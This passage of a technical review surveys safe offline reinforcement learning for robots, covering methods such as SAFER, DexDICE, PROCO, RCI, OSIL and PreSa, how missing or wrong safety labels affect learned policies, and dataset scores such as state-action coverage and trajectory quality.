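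The outcome also depends on how much reward the careful runs earn. If they earn only 10, the algorithm picks the shortcut, which scores 15, even though its estimate of the shortcut's cost is accurate. An adjustable penalty would rise in this case, but it too depends on accurate cost estimates.

Even a perfect learner would sometimes take the shortcut, because a cost budget permits it. If the budget is 20 and careful runs earn a reward of 20, the best mixture of careful and shortcut runs takes the shortcut one time in three, for an average cost of exactly 20 and an average reward of about 23.3. Better data would not prevent this behaviour, so a designer who doesn't want it needs a hard constraint.

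Liu and colleagues tested the effect of temptation by removing trajectories from the DSRL datasets. They made a "tempting" dataset by deleting the higher-reward trajectories from the low-cost half of the reward-cost plot, and a "low-reward" dataset by deleting the higher-reward trajectories from the high-cost half.

On the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, the tempting datasets usually led to policies with high reward and high cost, while the low-reward datasets tended to lower the cost. The tempting datasets were made without adding unsafe runs, so a dataset can become more dangerous just by losing its best safe examples. This suggests that collecting fast, safe runs may help as much as deleting unsafe ones. However, the published comparison averages over whole groups of tasks, and the two deletions may remove different numbers of trajectories.

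### An early case for training on unsafe examples

Before DSRL existed, *SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022) argued that leaving out unsafe data can backfire. The paper studied methods that learn reusable skills from demonstrations, then use them to learn new tasks by online reinforcement learning. The skills come from a generative model that learns to give useful actions a high probability. If the model trains only on safe actions, it may also give unsafe ones a high probability, because generative models sometimes do this with inputs unlike their training data.

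Their method, SAFER, trains on both kinds of action. Its objective raises the probability of safe actions and lowers that of unsafe ones:

$$\log p(a_{\text{safe}}\mid s,z)-\lambda\log p(a_{\text{unsafe}}\mid s,z).$$

Here $z$ is a "safety variable" that a second network infers from recent camera images. It can record, for example, the position of an obstacle that the current image doesn't show. The full objective also has a term that keeps $z$ close to a simple prior distribution.

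Slack and colleagues tested the method on simulated grasping tasks inspired by the board game Operation. A robot arm had to lift an object out of a box without touching the box. A scripted controller with added noise supplied the training data, which had a safety label for every step. The team then trained a policy on each of six test tasks for 50,000 steps.

| Method | Range of success rates | Violations over all six tasks |
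|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 21% to 89% | 2,840 |
| PARROT, skills from positive examples only | 0% to 34% | 10,539 |
| PARROT with an added context variable | 1% to 27% | 18,481 |
| Learning from scratch | 0% to 2% | 9,656 |

The violation totals are sums of the averages for each task. PARROT's total was slightly higher than that of learning from scratch, so skills learned from good examples alone did not make training safer overall. PARROT had three times as many violations on the first task but far fewer on the third.

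Unsafe examples explain only part of the improvement. When Slack and colleagues kept the unsafe data but removed the safety variable, success on two tasks never exceeded 10% and violations were high. The added context variable didn't help PARROT avoid violations either, so SAFER seems to need both the unsafe data and the safety variable. SAFER also uses labelled unsafe data to restrict the policy to a range of skills in which at most 15% of actions are unsafe. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not learn general safety constraints if nobody can record or simulate unsafe examples.

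### Varying the number, safety and performance of demonstrations

A dataset rarely contains many runs that are both fast and safe. *DexDICE* therefore uses a few safe demonstrations, which may be slow, and a few fast ones, which may be unsafe. It also uses a larger set of unlabelled runs and trains without reward or cost labels.

The aim is to behave as much like the fast demonstrations as possible without leaving the region that the safe demonstrations cover. If $\mu^{\pi}$, $\mu_P$ and $\mu_S$ are the occupancies of the policy, the fast demonstrator and the safe demonstrator, the task is

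$$\min_{\pi}\ D(\mu^{\pi}\,\|\,\mu_P)\quad\text{while keeping}\quad \operatorname{supp}(\mu^{\pi})\subseteq\operatorname{supp}(\mu_S).$$

The function $D$ measures how much two distributions differ, and $\operatorname{supp}$ denotes the set of state-action pairs with nonzero probability. This constraint limits which pairs the policy may use but not how often. If a safe demonstrator takes the efficient route once and a slow detour nine times, the policy could take the efficient route every time.

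The method estimates the safe region by training a classifier to tell the safe demonstrations from the unlabelled runs. It then sets a cutoff on the classifier's score that excludes just under 1% of the pairs in the safe demonstrations, and treats every pair above the cutoff as safe.

In a controlled test on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the team mixed runs from its four kinds of policy, which were either safe or unsafe and earned either high or medium reward. The safe demonstrations combined safe runs with high and medium reward, while the fast demonstrations combined high-reward runs from safe and unsafe policies, so the team could vary one property at a time.

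| What varied | Range | What stayed fixed | Where DexDICE had trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of safe demonstrations | 2 to 20 | 10 fast demonstrations | 2 demonstrations |
| Number of fast demonstrations | 2 to 20 | 10 safe demonstrations | None reported |
| Share of high-reward runs among the safe demonstrations | 5% to 95% | 20 demonstrations of each kind | None reported |
| Share of safe runs among the fast demonstrations | 5% to 95% | 20 demonstrations of each kind | 5% |

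Two fast demonstrations were enough to learn from, but two safe ones were too few to estimate the safe region reliably. When only 5% of the fast demonstrations were safe, fast and safe behaviour overlapped too little. In the other settings, DexDICE stayed within the cost limit and had the highest reward of the methods that did. The competing methods deteriorated sharply as demonstration quality fell.

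These results are averages over six tasks from the Circle and Velocity families, where the danger is a fixed boundary or a speed limit. Randomly scattered hazards might require more safe demonstrations. The unlabelled data always contained all four kinds of run, so the experiment shows how many examples someone must identify as safe or fast, not how many runs the whole dataset needs.

With 10 demonstrations of each kind, DexDICE met the cost limit on 31 of the 38 DSRL tasks, while a clone of the fast demonstrations met it on 5. DemoDICE-S, a variant of an earlier method, penalizes the policy for differing from the safe demonstrations, whereas DexDICE only confines it to their region. DemoDICE-S met the limit on 32 tasks but had lower average reward in every simulator, for example 0.27 compared with 0.37 in Safety-Gymnasium. The main benefit of the region constraint was therefore higher reward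 at a similar level of safety.

In a test with a real wheeled robot, one operator recorded 114 runs by joystick, 10 of them deliberately aggressive and 10 deliberately cautious. DexDICE reached the goal in all 10 trials, took about 17 seconds and never came too close to an obstacle. A policy cloned from the cautious runs succeeded in 8 trials, took about 36 seconds and spent 3.8% of the time too close to an obstacle. Ten successes in ten trials is encouraging but compatible with a true success rate of about 75%.

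*DexDICE* proves that an ideal policy would, with high probability, never enter the unsafe region, assuming that the safe demonstrations contain no unsafe state-action pairs. The DSRL tests may not meet this assumption, because a trajectory there counts as safe if its total cost is under a threshold, even if some of its steps are in hazards. The guarantee also does not cover the policy that actually runs, because that policy gives every action some probability, including actions outside the safe region.

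### Why some datasets contain no violations

In high-stakes settings, people try to prevent the events a cost model would learn from. Suppose a robot moves towards a wall at 1 m/s and its own brakes can slow it by 1 m/s every second, so it needs half a metre to stop. If an operator triggers a stronger emergency brake when the wall is 30 cm away, the robot doesn't crash and every recorded step has a cost of 0. But without the operator, a robot controlled by a learned policy would hit the wall from the same state, whatever action the policy chose.

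*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls such states safe but infeasible. A clone can learn to approach the wall at full speed because the recordings contain this approach without marking it as dangerous.

A cost value function can't detect the problem either. If every recorded cost is 0, an estimate of 0 for every state and action fits the data perfectly. The backward update leaves this estimate unchanged, because $0+\gamma\times 0=0$. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because they would still include no dangerous behaviour to compare with the safe behaviour.

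Xue and colleagues removed all unsafe data from 17 Safety-Gymnasium datasets but kept states that varied in how close they were to an unavoidable violation. They then trained several existing methods on this data, setting the cost limit to 0 for methods that needed one. They counted a trained policy as safe if its average cost in testing was at most 10, which corresponds to a normalised cost of 1. Behaviour cloning had an average normalised cost of 4.44 and exceeded 1 on all 17 tasks. FISOR normally learns which states are still safe to continue from, but without unsafe data to learn this from, it mainly optimised for reward and had an average normalised cost of 10.70.

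The clone's result looks far worse than BC-Safe's average of 0.75 in Safety-Gymnasium, but the two tests differ. Xue and colleagues scored costs against a stricter limit and deliberately kept dangerous approaches in the data, whereas BC-Safe learned from whole runs that ended within budget.

### Generating the missing violations

If the recordings contain no unsafe examples, engineers have to supply information about danger in another way. They can, for instance, learn a barrier function from safe demonstrations by making assumptions about states the demonstrations don't cover. PROCO, a method by Xue and colleagues, instead uses a written safety rule and a model of the robot's motion to generate unsafe examples.

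1. **Write a cost function.** A large language model receives a description of the robot's observations and the safety rule. It writes a short program that labels each state as safe or unsafe, with instructions to be slightly stricter than the rule.
2. **Check the program.** It should flag all of 100 known unsafe samples and between 10% and 30% of the safe data. If it doesn't, the language model gets feedback and tries again, up to 10 times.
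3. **Learn how the robot moves.** Seven neural networks learn from the recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action. PROCO keeps the five most accurate.
4. **Simulate dangerous steps.** Starting from recorded states, PROCO applies the current policy's actions with some random noise and predicts what happens. It keeps only simulated trajectories in which the cost function reports a violation.
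5. **Learn which states are still avoidably safe.** PROCO combines the simulated violations with the recorded data, which it has also relabelled with the new cost function. The policy itself trains only on recorded actions, guided by the resulting estimates.

In one task, a robot had to stay at least 0.3 metres from hazards and avoid touching pillars. The first program flagged only 2% of the safe data. The second widened the margin around hazards to 0.6 metres and flagged 40%, so the third used 0.45 metres. In a walking task, the rule limited the robot's speed during each step, but the observations gave only its speed at the end of the step. The first program there missed two of the 100 unsafe samples as a result, so the language model had to add a wider margin.

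To learn which states are dangerous, PROCO gives each state a number $h(s)$, which might be −1 for a safe state and 1 for an unsafe one. For simulated transitions, it moves its estimate $Q_h(s,a)$ towards

$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\Big\{h(s),\ \max_{s'}\min_{a'}Q_h(s',a')\Big\}.$$

The minimum represents the robot acting as safely as it can from then on. The maximum over $s'$ selects the least safe predicted next state. A positive result means that PROCO predicts a violation even if the robot acts as safely as it can.

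This estimate becomes less reliable when the danger is many steps away. With an accurate model, a state from which every action leads to a violation within $t$ steps has a value of at least $-1+2\gamma^{t}$. At $\gamma=0.95$, this bound is positive for up to 13 steps. Model errors lower the bound by $\gamma^{t}\,t\,K\,\delta$, where $\delta$ is an upper limit on the prediction error per step and $K$ describes how strongly the expected violation depends on the predicted states. At the same $\gamma$, they lower it about six times as much at 10 steps as at one step.

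This is why Xue and colleagues want a cost function that is stricter than the written rule. A stricter function moves the apparent edge of a hazard outwards, closer to the recorded states, so a short simulation can reach it. By default, PROCO simulates only one step, and the backward updates pass the predicted danger to earlier states in the recordings.

### How well generated violations work

Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three offline methods: FISOR, CAPS and LSPC. All three imitate recorded actions but give more weight to those that look safe and rewarding. Xue and colleagues averaged the results over 17 tasks, three random seeds and 20 test runs.

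| Method | Cost without PROCO | Cost with PROCO | Reward without | Reward with | Tasks within limit, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0 and 15 |
| CAPS | 4.96 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 1 and 12 |
| LSPC | 6.99 | 1.44 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 2 and 8 |

The policies became much safer but earned much less reward. For the Point robot with eight hazards, FISOR's average time in hazards fell from 57 steps to just under 10, and its reward fell by about half. On several harder tasks, the reward was close to zero, so part of the safety improvement may come from robots avoiding hazards by making little progress.

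PROCO also made some policies less safe. LSPC's normalised cost rose from 2.19 to 5.86 on the Hopper task and from 0 to 2.08 on Walker2d. Xue and colleagues prove that adding PROCO won't make a recorded dangerous state look safe if it previously looked dangerous, however inaccurate the motion model is. But the theorem covers only estimates for recorded states, so it can't guarantee that a policy trained with them will behave more safely everywhere.

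Longer simulations had little effect on the speed-limit tasks, where the motion model was fairly accurate. In the navigation tasks, where motion was harder to predict, they made the policies somewhat less safe. Removing the motion model altogether made the policies much less safe, so even one-step predictions were useful. Using all the simulated data to train the policy and its reward estimates kept safety violations low but reduced the reward considerably, probably because model errors distorted those estimates.

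The quality of the written cost function also mattered. Without any feedback to the language model, FISOR with PROCO had an average normalised cost of 1.45. This fell to 0.90 with up to five rounds of feedback and 0.60 with up to ten. The feedback relied partly on the 100 known unsafe samples, so the main results come from a setting with some known violations. An engineer would also need a rule that a program can check from the robot's observations, which is easier to write for a distance limit than for an instruction such as "drive considerately".

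In another experiment, Xue and colleagues returned 10%, 20%, 50% or all of the unsafe data to the datasets. PROCO was much safer than plain FISOR when unsafe data were scarce. With all of the unsafe data returned, plain FISOR earned more reward, but PROCO still had the lower cost. PROCO's cost rose moderately as the unsafe data increased. Xue and colleagues suggest that this was because the policy, which still learns partly by imitation, had begun to copy the unsafe actions.

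## Errors and omissions in the safety labels

An algorithm can learn what to avoid from an unsafe run only if the run is labeled unsafe. A simulator can label every step, but people who supervise real machines rarely do. They may just stop the machine when something goes wrong, judge a run afterwards, or say which of two clips looks better.

### Four labels for one run

Suppose the Point robot makes a ten-step run. It heads for the goal, turns towards a hazard at step 4, is inside it from step 6 to step 8, and then drives out.

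| Kind of label | Label for this run | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at every step | 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 | The turn at step 4 led to the violation |
| Mark at the moment of failure | Failure at step 6 | How long the robot stayed in the hazard and how it got out |
| Verdict on the whole run | Unsafe | When the violation happened and how long it lasted |
| Comparison between two clips | Steps 6–10 are more dangerous than steps 1–5 | Whether either clip is acceptable |

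There are 1,024 ways to assign a cost of 0 or 1 to each of ten steps. The failure mark leaves 16 of these because only steps 7 to 10 remain unknown. The comparison leaves 386, and the verdict "unsafe" leaves 1,023. A verdict of "safe" determines all ten costs if "safe" means that no violation occurred. Verdicts are still useful because they are quick to collect, and *Certified Safety Curation* certifies a selected dataset from 200 of them.

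### Dangerous runs labelled as safe successes

In their 2023 preprint, Liu and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by using DSRL's label filter to give 1%, 5% or 10% of the high-cost trajectories a low total cost and a high total reward.

Errors in the labels made several algorithms perform much worse. Liu and colleagues single out CPQ on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, where its reward fell substantially and its cost rose. Even with correct labels, CPQ was unsafe on these tasks, with an average normalised cost of 2.79.

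A few false labels can matter a lot because they make dangerous runs look like the best ones. Suppose 600 of 1,000 runs are dangerous and 10% of those are falsely labelled safe. A filter that keeps only runs labelled safe would keep these 60 along with the 400 safe runs, so about 13% of its output would be dangerous. Algorithms that favour high reward and low recorded cost would rank the 60 runs especially highly.

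The experiment changed the cost and reward labels together, so it can't show how much harm the false cost labels did on their own. It also tested only the error of labelling dangerous runs as safe. Labelling safe runs as dangerous would probably make a policy more cautious.

### Spreading one failure mark over earlier steps

A failure mark puts the whole cost on the last step before the stop, although the mistake may have come earlier. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, spread this cost over the run. Their method, RCI, trains a neural network to predict from the steps so far whether a run will end in a violation. If $\hat C_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, the step receives the cost

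$$\tilde c_t=\hat C_t-\hat C_{t-1}.$$

The prediction before the first step counts as zero. A correction at the last step makes the costs add up to exactly 1 for an unsafe run and 0 for a safe run.

In the ten-step example, the recording stops at step 6. The predictions after each step might be 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95. The resulting costs are 0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.20, where the last figure includes a correction of 0.05. Half the cost now falls on step 4, when the robot turned towards the hazard.

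RCI then trains a policy on the new costs with BCQ-Lag. A cost value function should be easier to learn from these costs because training no longer has to trace every danger back from a single step.

Gelo and colleagues prove that spreading the cost doesn't change which policies meet the budget or which of them is best, however poor the predictions are. The proof relies on each run's total cost staying the same, and it adds up costs without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.95, the example's cost would count as 0.77 if marked only at step 6 but 0.84 after spreading, so the two constraints would differ slightly. Poor predictions can still put the cost on the wrong steps, which makes the policy harder to learn.

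### How well RCI copes with different data and wrong marks

Gelo and colleagues tested RCI in HighwayEnv, a driving simulator in which a car must make progress through motorway traffic. They recorded 5,000 runs and cut each one off when the car came within 0.2 distance units of another vehicle. They compared RCI with methods including Sparse, which used the original failure marks, and Hazard, which used a classifier to estimate which steps were dangerous.

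The data came from policies trained to drive fast without regard for safety, from random actions, or from an equal mixture of the two. RCI reduced violations with all three sources. The reduction was roughly fivefold across the driving task and a robot-arm task.

On the mixed driving data, RCI's reward did not differ significantly from that of a policy trained without a cost limit ($p=0.35$). But each method had only a few training runs, so the test could easily have missed a moderate drop in reward. Under a strict cost limit, the policy kept a large distance from other cars and left the motorway, which is safe but doesn't accomplish the task.

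Two further tests introduced errors into the labels. One moved each failure mark by up to 15 steps in either direction. The other reversed the labels of 20% of the runs, removing the marks from unsafe runs and adding marks at random steps to safe ones. In these tests, violations rose more sharply for Sparse and Hazard than for RCI, while rewards remained stable. A mistimed mark still identifies the run as unsafe, which may help explain RCI's advantage.

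Gelo and colleagues conclude that failure marks contain enough information for safe offline learning. This is a strong claim given that their evidence comes from two simulated tasks with one safety rule each. They acknowledge that RCI finds statistical associations, not causes. For instance, if reckless drivers in the data usually keep to the left lane, RCI may assign a cost to driving there even when the lane is clear.

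### Learning from examples of what not to do

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) uses no reward or cost labels. It needs a small set of "non-preferred" runs, which earn high reward but are dangerous, and a large set of high-reward runs with varying costs.

OSIL trains a cost model to give non-preferred runs higher costs than mixed ones. It compares short excerpts, five steps long by default. If $C_N$ and $C_U$ are the estimated discounted costs of an excerpt from each set, the model's probability that the non-preferred one is more costly is

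$$\frac{e^{C_N}}{e^{C_N}+e^{C_U}}.$$

Training raises this probability. A second objective gives nearby steps of the same run similar internal representations. The policy then imitates the mixed runs while OSIL penalizes actions with a high estimated future cost.

Many of these comparisons are wrong or uninformative. Most steps of a dangerous run are safe, so an excerpt from one may be harmless, and some mixed runs are dangerous too. OSIL relies on non-preferred runs having a higher cost on average. For the Point robot with eight hazards, the average cost is 84 for non-preferred runs and 39 for mixed runs.

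Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on six DSRL tasks. Its policies were about as safe as those of CDT, which had the true reward and cost labels. However, the cost model recovered the true total costs well on only three tasks and partially on the other three. On one of those three, the Point robot's task, replacing the learned costs with the true ones raised the policy's reward.

OSIL's performance declined as the number of non-preferred runs fell from 50 to 5. It also declined when runs from the mixed set replaced 10%, 20% or 50% of the non-preferred ones. At 20%, OSIL still outperformed the competing methods on the one task tested. Some of the replacements may also have been dangerous, so the true error rate could be lower than these percentages.

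OSIL and every competing method failed when the non-preferred runs were both dangerous and low in reward. Burnwal and colleagues explain that a robot can earn little reward in many ways, such as standing still or driving in circles, and a small set of runs can't cover them all. Anyone collecting non-preferred runs should therefore choose ones that are bad because they are dangerous.

### Separate feedback on progress and safety

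A labeller's preference for one clip over another may reflect its speed, its safety or both. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, therefore have labellers judge separately which clip in a pair makes better progress and whether each is safe.

Their method, PreSa, adjusts the policy directly, without a reward or cost model. It starts from a behaviour clone $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and gives each clip $\sigma$ the score

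$$\psi(\sigma)=\beta\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The score is high if the new policy is more likely than the clone to take the actions in the clip. Training raises the scores of preferred clips relative to their partners. A constraint also pushes safe clips above the average score and unsafe clips below it. If a fast clip crosses a hazard, the two objectives pull in opposite directions, and an adjustable penalty sets the balance between them.

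Gong and colleagues created 10,000 pairs for each DSRL task, using the simulator's rewards and costs in place of human judgement. They scaled the cost limit to the length of the clip. For example, a limit of 20 over 1,000 steps becomes a limit of 1 for a 50-step clip. A run that spends 15 consecutive steps in a hazard is within the limit of 20, but a clip containing those steps counts as unsafe.

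PreSa met the cost limit on 31 of the 38 tasks, as many as BC-Safe, which uses the true costs of whole runs. A method that first learned reward and cost models met the limit on only about a dozen. PreSa's average normalised cost on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks was still over the limit at 1.23, partly because its cost on the Hopper task was 5.89.

The team also reversed some of the labels on four tasks. With 20% of the safety labels wrong, PreSa's cost rose from 0.09 to 0.92 on BallRun and from 0.72 to 1.20 on DroneCircle. With 30% wrong, the cost exceeded the limit on both tasks. When the team instead reversed up to 30% of the preferences, the cost stayed within the limit on all four tasks, although the reward on DroneCircle fell from 0.54 to 0.18.

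### What happened when unsafe clips could not be preferred

Gong and colleagues tested a filter on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks that kept only pairs in which the preferred clip was safe. Such a filter is meant to stop the policy from learning to favour unsafe behaviour.

| Task | Cost, all pairs | Cost, filtered | Reward, all pairs | Reward, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.09 | 5.46 | 0.19 | −0.08 |
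| CarRun | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| DroneRun | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| AntRun | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| BallCircle | 0.03 | 5.03 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| CarCircle | 0.91 | 3.23 | 0.08 | −0.10 |
| DroneCircle | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.54 | −0.26 |
| AntCircle | 3.78 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.81 | 1.77 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

Average cost more than doubled, and Gong and colleagues conclude that reward information matters even for unsafe trajectories. The fall in reward on all eight tasks supports this, because the filter removes every comparison between two unsafe clips, and these comparisons can still show which clip makes better progress.

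The effect on safety is less clear. Cost rose sharply on three tasks, fell on four and stayed at zero on one. On three of the four where it fell, reward was close to zero or negative, so the policies may have become safer by doing very little.

The filter also removes a lot of data. At a budget of 10, about 80% of the BallRun clips are unsafe, so if preferences were unrelated to safety, only about 2,000 of the 10,000 pairs would remain. This loss alone probably doesn't explain the higher costs, because costs were far lower in a separate test with just 100 randomly chosen pairs (1.67 on BallRun, 0.77 on BallCircle and 1.55 on CarCircle) than after filtering.

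The change in the mix of clips is a more likely explanation. After filtering, every preferred clip is safe, so a much smaller share of the remaining clips is unsafe. PreSa is also sensitive to the relative weight of safe and unsafe clips, and settings that worked for the full data may not suit the filtered data. The experiment shows that this filter can harm PreSa, but not that every algorithm needs unsafe data. It also didn't test the effect of adding unsafe clips to a dataset.

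### Simulated labels and human judgement

Almost all of these experiments used labels from a simulator. Gelo and colleagues used an automatic distance rule, and Burnwal and colleagues chose their non-preferred runs using DSRL's costs and rewards. The errors that researchers added deliberately were also mostly random, whereas people tend to repeat the same mistake.

Suppose 90% of runs that pass through one situation end in a violation, compared with 10% for another. If 20% of all labels are wrong at random, the apparent rates are 74% and 26%, so the first situation still looks more dangerous. But if a supervisor always overlooks the kind of violation that occurs in the first situation, that situation's apparent rate is zero, no matter how many runs the supervisor labels.

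Gong and colleagues ran a small test with human feedback on two simulated driving tasks, a junction and a U-turn. Human evaluators judged 85% of PreSa's behaviour safe, compared with 77% for a method trained on a single overall preference and 63% for the method with separate reward and cost models. The evaluators didn't know which method had produced each run. But the test used only ten runs per method across three seeds, and the researchers did not measure how often the labellers were wrong. If labellers and evaluators overlooked the same dangers, the safety scores would not show it.

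## Tools for inspecting a dataset and tracing failures to it

Before training a policy, engineers can compute summary scores for the dataset to help find gaps, wrong labels or an unhelpful mix of runs, which are hard to spot by scrolling through two million recorded steps. If the trained policy later fails, they can try to trace the failure to particular recordings.

### Coverage, quality and entropy

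*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced two scores that later researchers have reused. **State-action coverage**, or SACo, is the number of different state-action pairs $u(\mathcal{D})$ in a dataset, divided by the number in a reference dataset of the same size from the same task:

$$\mathrm{SACo}(\mathcal{D})=\frac{u(\mathcal{D})}{u(\mathcal{D}_{\text{ref}})}.$$

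The reference in that study is everything an online learner recorded during its training, which usually includes very varied behaviour. **Trajectory quality**, or TQ, places the dataset's average return $\bar g(\mathcal{D})$ on a scale from a random policy to an expert, where a run's return is its total discounted reward:

$$\mathrm{TQ}(\mathcal{D})=\frac{\bar g(\mathcal{D})-\bar g(\mathcal{D}_{\text{random}})}{\bar g(\mathcal{D}_{\text{expert}})-\bar g(\mathcal{D}_{\text{random}})}.$$

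If random runs earn 2 on average, expert runs earn 22 and the dataset's runs earn 12, TQ is 0.5.

SACo gives a pair that occurs once as much weight as a pair that occurs 900 times. **Entropy** also reflects how evenly the steps spread over the pairs. If $p(s,a)$ is a pair's share of the steps, then

$$H(\mathcal{D})=-\sum_{s,a}p(s,a)\log p(s,a),$$

and $e^{H}$ is the effective number of pairs. Suppose a 1,000-step dataset contains 100 different pairs. If each occurs 10 times, the effective number is 100. If one pair occurs 901 times and the other 99 occur once each, it is only about 2.2. The 2021 study preferred the plain count because it is easier to interpret, and entropy gave similar results.

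Counting works well only if states repeat. Each state of the Point robot is a list of 60 decimal numbers, so practically every recorded pair is unique, and any two datasets of the same size have almost the same count. Rounding the numbers creates repeats, but the score then depends on how coarse the rounding is.

Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2021), in *Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried a simpler substitute for such systems. They drew a box from the lowest to the highest value of each state variable and calculated how much of the possible state space it filled. This measure didn't correlate with exploration or performance, so they dropped it. One likely reason is that a few extreme states can produce a large box that is almost empty.

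One measure of a dataset is how varied its recorded actions are. A neural network learns to predict the average action in each recorded state and the spread around that average, and the score is the average predicted spread. The predicted spread tends to be too high for states that rarely appear in the data.

### The cost-reward plot

None of these scores uses the recorded costs, but the cost-reward plot that Liu and colleagues used to build DSRL does. It shows each run as a point positioned by its total cost and total reward. A line at the cost budget separates the runs that stay within the budget from those that exceed it.

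Suppose 60 of the Point robot's 2,000 runs stay within a budget of 20, and the best of these earns a reward of 15, while the remaining runs earn up to 30. An engineer can see before training that BC-Safe would have only 3% of the runs to copy, and that exceeding the budget can double the reward. An algorithm that underestimates costs is likely to favor high-reward behavior that exceeds the budget when trained on such a dataset.

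The plot is only as good as the cost labels and, like DSRL's density filter, it ignores where the robot went.

### Two datasets with identical scores

Suppose the floor is a five-by-five grid, with the start in the bottom-left corner, the goal in the top-right corner and a hazard in the middle. The robot moves one square at a time, so the shortest runs take eight moves.

Dataset A contains 50 runs along the bottom and right edges of the floor and 50 along the left and top edges. Dataset B contains 50 runs along each of two routes. One goes right, right, up, right, up, up, up, right, and the other is its mirror image. Both routes pass directly beside the hazard without entering it.

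| Measure | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Different state-action pairs | 16 | 16 |
| Effective number of pairs | 16 | 16 |
| Moves needed to reach the goal | 8 | 8 |
| Total cost of each run | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs recorded in the four squares beside the hazard | 0 of 16 | 4 of 16 |

If reward depends only on reaching the goal quickly, datasets A and B have the same SACo, TQ and entropy, and all 200 runs fall on the same point of the cost-reward plot. But only B includes examples of what to do beside the hazard. In 50 of them, the robot is in the square below the hazard and moves right instead of up. If something pushes the robot into that square, a policy trained on A has no data on which action to take there.

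B also has a disadvantage, because a policy that copies it passes so close to the hazard that one wrong move is enough to enter it. The last row of the table gives an engineer a reason to look more closely, but computing that row requires knowing where the hazards are.

### How well the scores predict reward

The 2021 study created 150 datasets from six simulated tasks, using five kinds of behaviour, from random to expert. It then trained each of nine algorithms on every dataset with five random seeds, producing 6,750 policies.

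Behaviour cloning did well on datasets with high trajectory quality (TQ). Deep Q-networks, which pick whichever action has the highest estimated value, needed high state-action coverage (SACo). Algorithms that stay close to the recorded behaviour did well if either score was high or both were moderate.

The study measured only reward. It also scored each training run by the best policy the run produced at any point, identified by testing policies in the simulator. An engineer without a simulator couldn't select a policy this way and might end up with a worse one.

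Swazinna and colleagues also studied reward, using 28 simulated datasets. Their second indicator is the gap between the best and average returns, divided by the average. They report that it tracked the improvement achieved by published algorithms quite well, apart from two extreme outliers.

This indicator can be misleading about safety. If half of the Point robot's runs are dangerous shortcuts with a reward of 30 and the other half are careful runs with a reward of 20, the score is (30 − 25) / 25 = 0.2, and all of that apparent potential comes from the shortcuts.

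*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang, 2025) applied SACo and TQ to factory scheduling, where a policy assigns operations to machines to finish all jobs as early as possible. The training schedules came from simple dispatching rules, a genetic algorithm, both together, or random choices. The table shows how much longer the learned schedules took than the best known ones, for the paper's own algorithm, CDQAC, and for behaviour cloning.

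| Training data | SACo | TQ | Excess time, CDQAC | Excess time, cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatching rules | 1.00 | 0.58 | 12.3% | 29.1% |
| Genetic algorithm | 2.96 | 0.89 | 13.1% | 13.9% |
| Rules and genetic algorithm | 3.96 | 0.81 | 11.3% | 22.4% |
| Random choices | 7.70 | 0.58 | 10.7% | 21.9% |

CDQAC learned best from random schedules, even though those schedules were poor. Across eight datasets, including four that mixed random actions into the dispatching rules, the rank correlation between SACo and excess time was −0.95, so broader coverage went with better schedules. Excess time had a correlation of 0.16 with TQ and 0.58 with the distance from good schedules to the nearest training data. Neither correlation was statistically significant with so few datasets.

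Cloning worked best on the genetic algorithm's data, which had the highest TQ. Another algorithm, which avoids evaluating unrecorded actions, did worst on the random data. As in the 2021 study, how useful a score is therefore depends on the algorithm that will use the data.

Part of the difference in SACo reflects dataset size, since each scheduling problem had 100 random schedules but only 16 from the dispatching rules. Size can't explain all of it, because the genetic algorithm's 200 schedules had less than half the coverage of the random ones.

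Van Remmerden and colleagues think random data succeeds in scheduling because the reward at each step measures progress on the true objective and all schedules for a problem have the same number of steps. When they gave each run a 10% chance of ending at every step, the excess time rose from 11.6% to 39.1% for random data and from 11.9% to 27.4% for dispatching rules.

This matters for safety datasets because supervisors often stop a machine at the first violation. That cuts reckless runs short, so they contain few later states and the advantage of random data may disappear. The scheduling study measured only completion time, so it provides no direct evidence about safety.

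### A coverage measure tested against cost

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, measured cost for in-context policies, which keep their weights fixed and adapt to a new task using the history of their own attempts. At each step, the policy also receives as input the reward it should still collect and its remaining cost budget.

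They divided the possible combinations of these two numbers into a 20 × 20 grid and checked which cells the training data occupied. They also calculated an entropy score that reaches 1 when the steps are spread evenly over all 400 cells. One training set always started with the largest budget, and the other started with varying budgets. The last two columns show how varying the budget changed the average cost of two methods, Safe AD and A-Lag, on new tasks.

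| Task | Occupied cells, fixed → varying | Entropy, fixed → varying | Cost, Safe AD | Cost, A-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 179 → 400 | 0.55 → 0.94 | Lower | Lower |
| PointGoal | 40 → 40 | 0.35 → 0.55 | Higher | Higher |
| CarGoal | 40 → 40 | 0.37 → 0.56 | Higher | Lower |
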